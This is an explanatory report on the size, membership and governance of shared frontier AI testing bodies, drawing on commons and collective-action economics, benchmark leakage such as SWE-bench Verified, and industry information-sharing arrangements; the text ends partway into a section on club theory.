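# How large and how broad a shared frontier AI testing body should be

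## What a shared testing body is and how its size is measured

A shared frontier AI testing body is an arrangement in which several organisations pool the safety testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They may share the tests, the people who run them, access to the models, or the results. Members can be companies that develop the models, independent testing organisations, governments, or a mixture. Pooled evaluation ranges in size from pairs of companies to a consortium of several hundred organisations under NIST, the US standards agency.

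### Evaluations and the people who run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit with six member companies, describes three common methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with standard scoring, which lets testers compare models with one another and over time. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. A controlled trial measures the model's effect on its users. In a biology trial, for instance, one group might use a frontier model and another only web search while both attempt steps in synthesizing a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results gives an estimate of the extra risk from the model.

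A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds guardrails, and testers may retrain the model or attach extra tools to draw out an ability. A safeguard evaluation comes after the guardrails are in place, and testers need to repeat it when the developer retrains the model or builds it into a larger system. Outsiders can attempt some safeguard testing through the public product, but maximal capability testing usually needs a version of the model that the public never gets, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation unless it publishes the model itself.

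Developers test their own models with full access, but they have an obvious interest in the results. Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR have less stake in the product but depend on developers for access. Governments have also set up their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) give an early and detailed account of the problems that arise when testing teams work separately, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Skilled testers are scarce, and if nobody divides up the work, several teams may test for one danger while no team tests for another. In their example, half of all evaluators work on deception and none on long-horizon planning or the concentration of power. They object to unplanned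 repetition, but some repetition is useful because the science is young and important results need a second team to check them.

Developers may also shop around for a lenient tester. If the law requires every model to pass an accredited evaluator before release and lets the developer choose the evaluator, the least demanding one will win the most business, because a pass counts the same whoever issues it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect the problem to grow over time, because an evaluator that reports few risks has little reason to invest in better methods and so finds even fewer. They also expect people to get used to clean reports, so that whoever eventually delivers a bad one will face more disapproval. They reason from incentives and offer no data on how lenient paid evaluators are. Their real cases come from press reports about Facebook and Google and concern pressure inside companies.

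Some findings never reach the people who need them. In 2023 evaluators had no common channel, so they learned about dangerous capabilities and faulty methods through personal contacts, academic papers, or lucky searches of preprints. They also lacked shared definitions and common rules for reporting results.

### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium that would stand between developers, evaluators and governments. As a rough illustration, if six developers, six evaluators and ten governments each had to deal separately with every organisation of the other two kinds, there would be 36 + 60 + 60 = 156 relationships. A consortium could reduce that to 22, but only if its members let it deal with the others on their behalf. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that it could also make coordination harder by adding a layer.

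They gave it three objectives:

- to act as go-between for evaluators, developers, governments and others such as academics, including when a dangerous finding calls for a joint response
- to set and implement standards quickly
- to advise regulators, both on building their own capacity to assess risk and on certifying that evaluators are competent

A joint response could mean a coordinated pause, an idea from earlier work by Alaga and Schuett. If one model showed a dangerous capability in an evaluation, developers would stop training or deploying it and any other models that might have the same capability.

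Before training a system, a developer would apply to the consortium, which would class the system as "frontier" or "fringe" based mainly on the planned scale of computation. Fringe systems are advanced, but at a level that evaluators already understand. Both classes would face equally rigorous tests, but frontier systems would also undergo continuous red-teaming during training, because nobody can list their dangerous capabilities in advance. Once the frontier advanced, systems of the old frontier's scale would be classed as fringe, and commercial firms, or possibly software, could do much of the testing.

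For frontier systems, the consortium could choose the testers instead of the developer. Evaluators would earn accreditation for particular risks, such as biological or cyber risk, and would compete for a limited number of certificates for each. The consortium would then divide the evaluations of each model among accredited organisations according to their strengths, and each would write a report recommending approval or rejection. The consortium could also fix prices, so that it could pay enough to attract evaluators to unpopular risks. It might hide the evaluator's identity from the developer so that an evaluator would not lose future work by recommending rejection. The authors caution that price fixing might need an exception from US antitrust law, and that anonymity may be unrealistic in a field where most people know each other.

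Independence was already a sore point. Their list of publicly known outside evaluators in September 2023 had six names, and of the established ones they credited only the RAND Corporation with a strong record of objective research. They thought the others had strong ties to the labs. (One of the proposal's own authors worked at Apollo Research, which is on the list.)

The proposal is less specific about governance. It calls for independence, inclusivity, transparency and international cooperation, but does not recommend a structure. It does make two concrete suggestions. The first is that members without a conflict of interest would make decisions and write standards, while members with one would have a passive role. The second is that the consortium might borrow from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states contribute according to their GDP but have one vote each, and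 researchers keep substantial control over daily operations. The proposal leaves open whether funding would come from developers' fees, governments, or both.

Shared testing bodies have precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, employs auditors who inspect its own member countries, so one body can include both the auditors and those they audit. The Geosynthetic Institute, a consortium for the fabrics that engineers lay in soil, accredits laboratories, certifies products and writes standards, and its members include manufacturers and government agencies. But the authors see a limit to these comparisons. A country can keep out falsely labelled organic food that its neighbour lets in, but an unsafe AI system in a country outside the consortium can still harm the countries that joined.

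The authors list several ways the consortium could fail. It could turn into a lobby for developers or evaluators, write standards it couldn't enforce, or fall so far behind the industry that its standards stopped mattering. Leading labs might join only to steer testing towards their own interests, and other firms might join to learn from the rest while contributing nothing. Research consortia that depend on one large member can collapse when it leaves. International organisations have ended because their membership stayed small after the founding, and blockchain consortia have failed because they grew without changing how they operated. The authors give no target number of members, but if support is thin, they suggest a trial with a group of willing evaluators and at least one willing developer.

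Since then, governments and companies have built parts of this, mostly separately. Governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists nine countries and the European Union as its members. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement partly solves the problem of lost findings, at least for those firms.

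The accreditation scheme is the closest to being set up, though it is still a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tasks would include certifying independent auditors, according to 李's Chinese-language account of the same story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

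Companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company chooses its own auditor, the accord follows the arrangement that the 2023 proposal was meant to replace. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed independent monitors for AI labs, but monitors under state law differ from a body whose members pool their testing.

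### What "size" can mean

In this report, "size" means the number of members a body has. Size is a poor guide to how much testing a body does, so the models it has to test need to be counted separately. For example, three developers that each release five models a year give a body fifteen models to test, while ten governments that build no models give it none. Frontier coverage, the share of frontier models whose developers submit to the body's tests, is more useful than either count.

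"Scope" means the kinds of member a body has, the range of risks it covers and the strength of its powers. The range of risks can be narrow or very wide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names four workstreams, on biology, cyber, the security of AI and companies' safety frameworks. The "societal-scale" risks in the 2023 proposal also include economic harm, damage to financial systems and geopolitical instability, each of which needs testers with different training.

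A testing body's powers can change while its membership stays the same. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, a model would have to pass the body's assessment before deployment in the US market. The body could therefore go from advising developers to blocking deployments without any change in which companies belong to it.

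Two agreements from late 2026 show that an agreement with more signatories, and more kinds of them, can include fewer of the leading developers. The Paris call for AI safety and security has 16 signatories, six governments and ten companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six companies, and no other kind of organisation, attended the December meeting of signatories to the White House accord. Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are all in the White House accord, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call. Counting developers is a stand-in for measuring frontier coverage, since neither agreement has all its signatories submit models to one common tester. The White House accord also comes with deadlines, whereas BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments.

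Some of the counts in the table are older than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page named six companies in June 2025. In September 2026, the most recent new members in its news list were still Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. The International Network's count is a year old.

| Body or plan | Members (date of count) | Kinds of member | What is shared | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
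| Frontier Model Forum | 6 (June 2025; no later joiner in news list of September 2026) | Companies that develop or deploy frontier models | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Sets admission criteria |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 10 (December 2025) | 9 countries and the EU | Knowledge of evaluation methods | Coordination |
| White House AI accord | 6 (December 2026) | Companies | Minimum standards for internal controls | Commitments with deadlines; external auditors |
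| Paris call for AI safety and security | 16 (November 2026) | 6 governments, 10 companies | Disclosures of capabilities and risks; early warnings | Enforcement unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | 3 founders; membership undecided (September 2026) | Developers | Standards, incident-reporting rules, auditor certification | None yet |

### Free riding and three kinds of good

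Whether another member helps or hurts depends a good deal on what the members share. Economists classify shared goods by whether one person's use leaves less for the next person, and whether the providers can keep others out.

A flood wall that protects ten households beside a river is a public good. It protects all ten whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one household does not reduce the protection of the others.

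Public goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. Suppose that every $100 spent on the wall is worth $30 to each of the village's ten households. A household that pays $100 provides $300 of protection to the village but gets back only $30 itself. If all ten pay, each receives $300 of protection and ends up $200 ahead. If one holds back while the other nine pay, it ends up $270 ahead and they end up only $170 ahead. Every household therefore has the same reason to hold back, and if they all do, the wall doesn't get built.

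Now suppose some of the households take turns watching the river at night and text the group when the water rises. Adding a household to the list takes nothing from the others, and the group can exclude anyone, so the warnings are a club good. Households outside the group can't free ride, because they get no messages. But a household can still join, read every warning and never take a turn on watch. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared this kind of free riding in a consortium.

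The fish in the river are a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep anyone from fishing, and any fish that one household catches is gone for the other nine. A household that holds back mostly leaves more for its neighbours to take, so each has a reason to help catch fish faster than the stock can recover. Each extra household makes the fish run out sooner, unless they all agree on a limit and somebody checks the catch.

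## Deciding what the members will share

The members of a testing body can pool at least five things: test methods, held-out test questions, the time of expert evaluators, reports of threats and vulnerabilities, and public trust in the results. Held-out questions are ones that testers keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Some of these resources run out or lose value faster as a body grows, while others hardly do, so it makes sense to decide what to share before deciding how many members to have.

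### Which of the five are common-pool resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), challenged the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than the people who use them. Ostrom distinguished kinds of goods by how easily people can be excluded from them and how much they are depleted by use, and she treated both properties as matters of degree. Besides public goods, club goods and common-pool resources, she listed private goods such as food and cars, which people can easily be excluded from and which use depletes.

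| What the members pool | Can the body keep others out? | Does use leave less? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Only before publication | Very little | Club good, then public good |
| Held-out questions | Yes with one custodian; hardly, once members have copies | Yes, through exposure | Private good with one custodian; common-pool resource with many copies |
| Expert evaluators' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
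| Reports of threats and vulnerabilities | Yes | Very little | Club good |
| Public trust in the results | Outsiders partly, members hardly | Yes, through misuse | Common-pool resource |

A method for measuring whether a model helps someone make a pathogen works as well for the fortieth tester as for the first. If the body publishes the method, it becomes a public good, and it is hard to get anyone to pay for developing it. Developers could tune their models to a published method, but they have much less to tune to if the body keeps the test questions secret.

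Evaluators' time is scarce, and the body can decide whose model an expert tests and turn everyone else away, so it is rationing a private good, not managing a commons. The time starts to resemble a commons only if members can book as much as they like and split the bill equally. Suppose a week of testing costs $10,000. The member that books the week pays $1,000 of it in a body of ten and $250 in a body of forty, so the larger the body, the more weeks members will book that are hardly worth having. Charging each member for the time it uses fixes this, as long as the fee goes to the body, because an evaluator who collected it directly would have a reason to please the customer.

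Held-out questions become a true common-pool resource once every member has a copy, because no member can stop another from being careless, and one careless member spoils the questions for all of them. If a single custodian stores the questions instead, it can refuse access to everyone else.

Public trust in the body is also a resource the members share. Any member can cite the body's report when it launches a model, and the body will struggle to stop a member from overstating what the report found. If a developer announces that its model "passed" when the testers only looked at biology, and the model later helps with a cyberattack, people will discount the other members' reports too. Honest citations do no such damage and may even add to the trust. Limiting how often members cite the body would therefore not help much, and checking what they claim would help more.

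### How exposure spoils a test

Once a test question gets into a model's training data, it is no longer useful. It won't recover if people leave it alone for a while, as a fishery can, so somebody has to write another.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem is a real bug from an open-source project, and both the bug and its original repair are on the web. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's reference number. OpenAI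 also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

GPT-5 could see the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI had another model check that it had not given too much away. The experiment does not show how many points exposure added to any model's score, and the benchmark had other faults. Reviewers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. SWE-bench Verified's problems were also public from the start, so the case is good evidence of what exposure does to a test, but not of how often secret questions leak.

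SWE-bench Verified also gives an idea of how much expert time a testing body would need to replace questions it loses. To select the 500 problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. That makes 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept, and the set still had faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

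### Who should hold the secret questions

Suppose, for illustration, that every member has a copy of the questions and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. With *n* members, the probability that nobody leaks them in a year is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 94% for 3 members, 82% for 10 and 45% for 40. Over three years, a body of 10 has only a 55% chance of keeping the questions secret.

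The 2% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If each member's risk were 0.5%, a body of 40 would be about as safe as a body of 10 is at 2%. The formula also assumes that members leak independently, which is doubtful. Members that use the same contractor may leak together, which would make the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula implies. But a member of a large body may take less care, because it would be hard to trace a leak back to it.

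Central custody removes *n* from the formula, because one organisation keeps the questions, runs the tests and gives the members only the results. If that organisation has a 2% chance of leaking the questions in a year, the risk is 2% whether the body has 3 members or 40. Central custody is safer than giving copies to 10 members as long as the custodian's own risk is below 18% a year, or below 6% if there are only 3 members.

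In practice some of the link with *n* remains, because the custodian has to put the questions to each model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives the questions and could keep them. The last column of the table includes this risk, assuming that every member is a developer and that each round of testing adds a 0.2% risk per developer.

| Members | Every member has a copy | One custodian | One custodian, with exposure during tests |
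|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| 40 | 45% | 98% | 90% |

Developers can promise to delete what they receive. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Such a clause lowers the risk only if both companies honour it. Running the model on computers that the custodian controls would be a stronger safeguard, but the developer would then have to trust the custodian with the model.

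Central custody also stops members from seeing the questions and finding faults in them, and the SWE-bench audit suggests that there will be faults. The body could let a few outside reviewers see the questions, though this would add a few possible sources of leaks.

The body could also split the questions among its members. If each of ten members writes and keeps a tenth of them, there is still an 18% chance that somebody leaks, but a leak exposes only a tenth of the set. The expected loss is then 2% of the questions a year, however many members there are. However, a developer could train its model on its own tenth, so the body would have to exclude those questions from that developer's score.

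### Threat reports as a club good

Six companies already share reports of threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the March 2025 agreement, only member firms receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples for each of the three categories:

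- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who may be behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act autonomously

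The agreement also limits what a company may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as designing evaluations and strengthening safeguards. Without this limit, a company that described a worrying capability might help its rivals build it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their safety and security work. It said the Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update is the Forum's account of its own work, and it contains no count of reports, no example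 of a flaw that a member fixed because of a report, and no breakdown by company. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether all six members contribute or some mostly read what others share.

The members also use the channel for a more commercial purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' output, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its part, and the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. This is partly a safety matter, because copying can produce models without safeguards. But copying also costs the companies money, so each has a private reason to share what it knows about it. A company may not have such a reason to report its own model's flaws.

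Reading a report does not use it up, so excluding a developer that would fix the same flaw in its own model can seem wasteful, especially when the public would benefit from the fix. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. But a new member can reduce how much the others share. The Forum acknowledges that companies hold back if they fear that a report will lead to a regulatory penalty, a legal claim or an advantage for a competitor. If a regulator joins, for example, developers may stop writing candid reports, and every member would then have less to read. For reports, who joins therefore seems to matter more than how many join.

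### Ostrom's eight principles

The two true commons, shared secret questions and public trust, need rules that restrain the members. Experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues suggest that the users of a commons can set such rules for themselves, which economists used to doubt. In one series of laboratory games, eight players each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource whose return depended on what everyone else put in. They would have earned far more with a total of 36 tokens than with 64, the total that game theory predicted for self-interested players. Players who could not talk put in even more than 64. When players could talk, they cut back, although nothing bound them to their promises.

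Ostrom's team screened over 500 case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and coded the usable ones. She hoped to find specific rules that successful groups shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she looked for broader regularities. She published eight of them as "design principles" in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She never meant them as a recipe, and later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name.

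Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, concluded that most of the principles also apply, with some changes, to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. A testing body has features of both settings because it is small, like a village fishery, but deals with a technology that affects people everywhere.

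The first principle is to have clear boundaries around both the users and the resource. A testing body would need to list which questions are secret and which people, not only which organisations, may see them. Some critics cited in the review by Cox and colleagues think fixed boundaries are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access. A testing body could similarly give its members different levels of access. But questions are much easier to copy than fish or pasture, so an employee who moves to a rival can take them along and leave the originals in place.

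Second, rules should suit local conditions, and users should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. In one Andean irrigation system, farmers contribute to maintenance according to how much land they water. A testing body could charge a developer with five releases a year five times as much as a developer with one, and retire questions sooner if it has used them on many models. Reports of flaws are harder to value than money or testing time, because ten trivial flaws may matter less than one serious one, and a company that reports a flaw in its own model also risks its reputation.

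The third principle is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Giving every member of a testing body a vote would leave out many of the people affected. Farmers who weaken their irrigation rules run short of water themselves, but developers who weaken a safety test get an easier release and leave much of the risk to people outside the body. For global resources, Stern rewords the principle to give the whole range of interested and affected parties a meaningful part in making the rules.

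The fourth is monitoring, which means that somebody has to check what each user takes and what state the resource is in, and has to answer to the users for the quality of the checks. A testing body could log everyone who opens the question files, probe new models for memorised answers, as OpenAI did, and compare its members' public claims with what the testers found. Depletion would be harder for it to notice than for a fishing village, because a leaked test raises scores, which looks like progress, while overfishing leaves the nets empty. It's also risky for monitors to answer only to the members, since some members would prefer lenient ones. Stern wants monitors who are independent of the users and accountable to everyone affected.

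The fifth principle, graduated sanctions, is that penalties start small and rise when violations are repeated or serious. A farmer who takes water out of turn usually does limited damage, and a mild first penalty keeps him in the group. But a single leak can make a whole set of test questions useless, so a body that reserves serious penalties for a second leak will act too late. Small penalties make more sense for carelessness that could lead to a leak, such as sharing a password.

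The sixth principle is that members should have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. A developer that contests a bad result needs an answer before its release date, perhaps from a small panel that can see the raw data. Irrigation communities in New Mexico still use water-sharing agreements that courts reached over a century ago, but a ruling on an AI model may be out of date within months. The panel may also be unable to show the other members the evidence behind its ruling.

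Under the seventh principle, governments should not challenge users' right to make their own rules. Antitrust law is one obstacle to competing companies doing so. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of its agreement and the legal protections for it. But a government has better grounds for interfering with AI developers than with a village that manages its own forest, because the village bears most of the loss if it manages the forest badly. Stern accepts that it may be necessary to restrict users' autonomy where they can shift harm onto others.

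The eighth principle is nesting, in which small groups run their own affairs within larger ones. Irrigation associations, for example, often have a smaller group for each branch of a canal. A testing body could have separate groups for biology and cybersecurity under common rules, but this division would be less natural than one between canal branches, since the same model can pose both risks.

### How well the principles have held up

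Cox and colleagues scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so the opposition came more from theory than from fieldwork.

They also coded 77 individual cases of communities managing a shared resource, and split each of three principles in two. For each principle, they counted how often it was present in communities that succeeded and in those that failed. A case supports a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it.

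| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
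| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Cheap, quick dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and all but nesting have a statistically significant link with success at the usual 5% level. The strongest result is for monitors who belong to the community or answer to it, but this is also where a testing body differs most from a fishery. Villagers want honest monitors because they depend on the fish, whereas a developer may be better off with a monitor who overlooks problems. The result for proportional benefits is almost as strong and should be easier to apply, at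 least to fees and testing time.

The counts are limited because most case studies covered only some of the principles, leaving between 22 and 63 cases per row. The cases were not a random sample, and Cox and colleagues generally relied on the original researchers' judgment of whether a community had succeeded. A principle may also be associated with success without causing it, since a community that already gets on well will find it easier to agree on rules and keep them.

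It is less certain that the findings apply beyond local communities. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that they do, because the problem has the same basic structure at both scales. Stern is more cautious. The local commons that Ostrom studied had between tens and a few thousand users, who shared a culture and themselves stood to lose if the resource failed. A testing body with forty members is no larger than many of these. The greater difficulty is that most of the people who would suffer from a bad safety test are not members.

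Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems, so they leave the question of scale open. They also list the size of the user group among the important factors that the eight principles omit.

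## Setting the number of members

Ostrom's principles don't specify a number of members, but economists have argued about group size since at least 1965, when Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson claimed that larger groups fall further short of providing the amount of a shared good that would be best for their members. He expected very large groups to provide none unless somebody forced the members to contribute or rewarded them separately for contributing.

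### Olson's case for small groups

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $30m to build and is worth $100m in total to the developers that will use it. If there are three developers and they benefit equally, each gains about $33m, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the full cost. With six, each gains about $17m and none would pay alone. A member will pay alone if its share of the total benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which is 30% here.

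A group of six can still get its tests if one developer is large enough. If one developer receives 40% of the benefit and the other five receive 12% each, the large developer pays $30m for tests worth $40m to it and ends up $10m ahead. Each of the other five pays nothing and gains $12m. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large developer will also buy too few tests. If a further set costs $20m and is worth $40m to the group, the large developer's share is only $16m, so it won't buy them, although the group as a whole would gain.

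Olson thought a medium-sized group might or might not pay for a shared benefit. With six equal developers, any two could split the $30m cost and both come out slightly ahead, but each would prefer that two others paid. With 40 equal developers, each would gain $2.5m, so at least 13 would have to share the cost for each contributor to come out ahead. Finding 13 willing companies and bargaining over their shares also costs money, and Olson counted such organising costs as a separate reason why large groups fail.

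He supported the theory with evidence about committees. The sociologist John James had found that in one large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that took none averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4. This is weak evidence about how large a testing body should be, because it shows what size organisations chose for their working groups, but not that the groups worked because they were small. Reaching a decision is also a different problem from paying for something.

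Olson's remedy for large groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member does its share. A testing body already has such an incentive if it sends threat reports only to members that have paid their dues.

### Goods that cost the same for any number of users

The test suite example fixes the total benefit at $100m, so each new developer makes the others' shares smaller. That makes sense if the members share something that gets used up. But if the suite is a method that any number of developers can use equally well, each developer gains $33m whether there are three of them or thirty, and each would still be willing to pay $30m alone.

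Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, was an early critic of Olson on this point. Esteban and Ray (2001) write that the critics reversed Olson's result, holding that a larger group will provide more of a good that is fully public. They add that some of the critics suggested this without formally proving it.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, found that which side is right depends on whether the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. In one of their examples, a university department shares all its computer terminals. A professor who buys a $500 terminal gains a tenth of full access in a department of 10, but only a hundredth in a department of 100. The purchase is therefore worthwhile to her only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or $50,000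 in the large one. Olson's argument is correct here because each extra colleague adds to the number of terminals the department needs.

In another example, a university computer centre can join an early international network called BITNET for a fixed fee, and one user has to pay the whole fee. Suppose one user in 100 is both willing and able to do so. The chance that a centre with *n* users has at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 users, about 60% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. (The formula has the same form as the one for leaked test questions. Extra members make it more likely that somebody is generous, and also that somebody is careless.)

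A larger group may even need fewer contributors, and fewer contributors are easier to organise. Suppose a shared program costs $125 and users would give $5 each on average. If every user would give exactly $5, it takes 25 of them to buy the program, however large the group is. But if a few would give much more, a larger group needs fewer contributors because it has more of these generous users. With the moderately uneven spread that Oliver and Marwell chose, it takes 15 contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

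A testing body can't count on much of this advantage. The groups in these examples resemble random samples from a large population, so a bigger group contains more big contributors. But there are few frontier developers, and the largest are well known. Once those have joined, a twentieth member will probably be a small company that does little to improve the chance that somebody can fund an expensive set of tests. A body that lacks the largest developers won't make up for their absence by adding smaller ones.

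### What happened in experiments with up to 100 people

Economists have also tested Olson's claim in the laboratory. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each round, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent, while a token in the group account earned less than a cent for its owner and the same amount for every other member of the group. Most of the experiments had ten rounds.

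At a return of 0.30, for example, a token in the group account paid 0.3 cents to each person, or three cents in total in a group of ten. This is the same rate of return as the flood wall. As with the wall, each student earned more by keeping their tokens, but the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

Groups of 100 are expensive to pay and don't fit into a laboratory, so in 77 of the experiments the students made their decisions over several days or weeks and earned up to three extra points on their course grade. In the other ten, they made their decisions in a single session and earned cash.

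| Return to each member | Group sizes | Contributions to the group account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | No discernible difference between sizes |
| 0.30 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 |
| 0.03 | 40 | Fell substantially from round to round |

Large groups therefore did no worse than small ones when each member's return stayed the same, and at a return of 0.30 they did better. The grade points don't seem to explain this, since contributions were even higher in three cash experiments with groups of 40.

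These results apply better to a test method than to evaluators' time. The experimenters kept each member's return constant, so the total benefit grew with the group, as it does when more developers can use the same method. At a return of 0.30, each token produces 30 cents in total in a group of 100, compared with 1.2 cents in a group of four. In Olson's argument, each member's return shrinks as the group grows. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), an earlier study with groups of 4 and 10, found that larger groups did worse when each member's return was also lower.

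In the experiments with 40 people and a return of 0.03, a token again produced 1.2 cents in total, the same as in a group of four at 0.30. Contributions were low in both group sizes, at about the same level. So even when a tenfold increase in size cut each person's return to a tenth, the larger group did not do clearly worse.

Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute partly to encourage others, and that they are more likely to recover what they give in a large group. If one student in a group of four gives a token at a return of 0.30, the other three must give an average of 0.78 tokens each for her to break even. In a group of 100, the others need to give only 0.02 each. In the group of 40 with a return of 0.03, they would have to give 0.83 each, which is close to the figure for the group of four. The idea doesn't explain why group size made no difference at a return of 0.75.

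None of the groups came close to full cooperation. By the last round, more than a third of the students in two groups of 100 gave none of their tokens, while 15–20% gave all of them. Some of this free riding was due to absence. The software counted anyone who failed to log on as keeping all their tokens, and roughly 35–45% of students in the 100-person groups failed to log on in the later rounds. A testing body has the same problem when members stop taking part.

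Contributions also tended to fall over time, but more slowly when there were more rounds to go. In two experiments with 40 rounds, they fell from an average of 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. In one experiment with 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. This is mildly encouraging for a permanent body, which has no final round, though the evidence comes from three groups of ten experienced students playing for small sums. Unlike the students, developers have very unequal stakes, know who the other members are, and can negotiate with them. The experiments are good evidence that group size alone doesn't cause free riding, but they can't be used to predict how much a testing body's members will contribute.

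### The cheapest size for a club

Even if adding members doesn't make the others less willing to pay, members can still get in one another's way. The economist James Buchanan based his theory of clubs on this crowding in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965).

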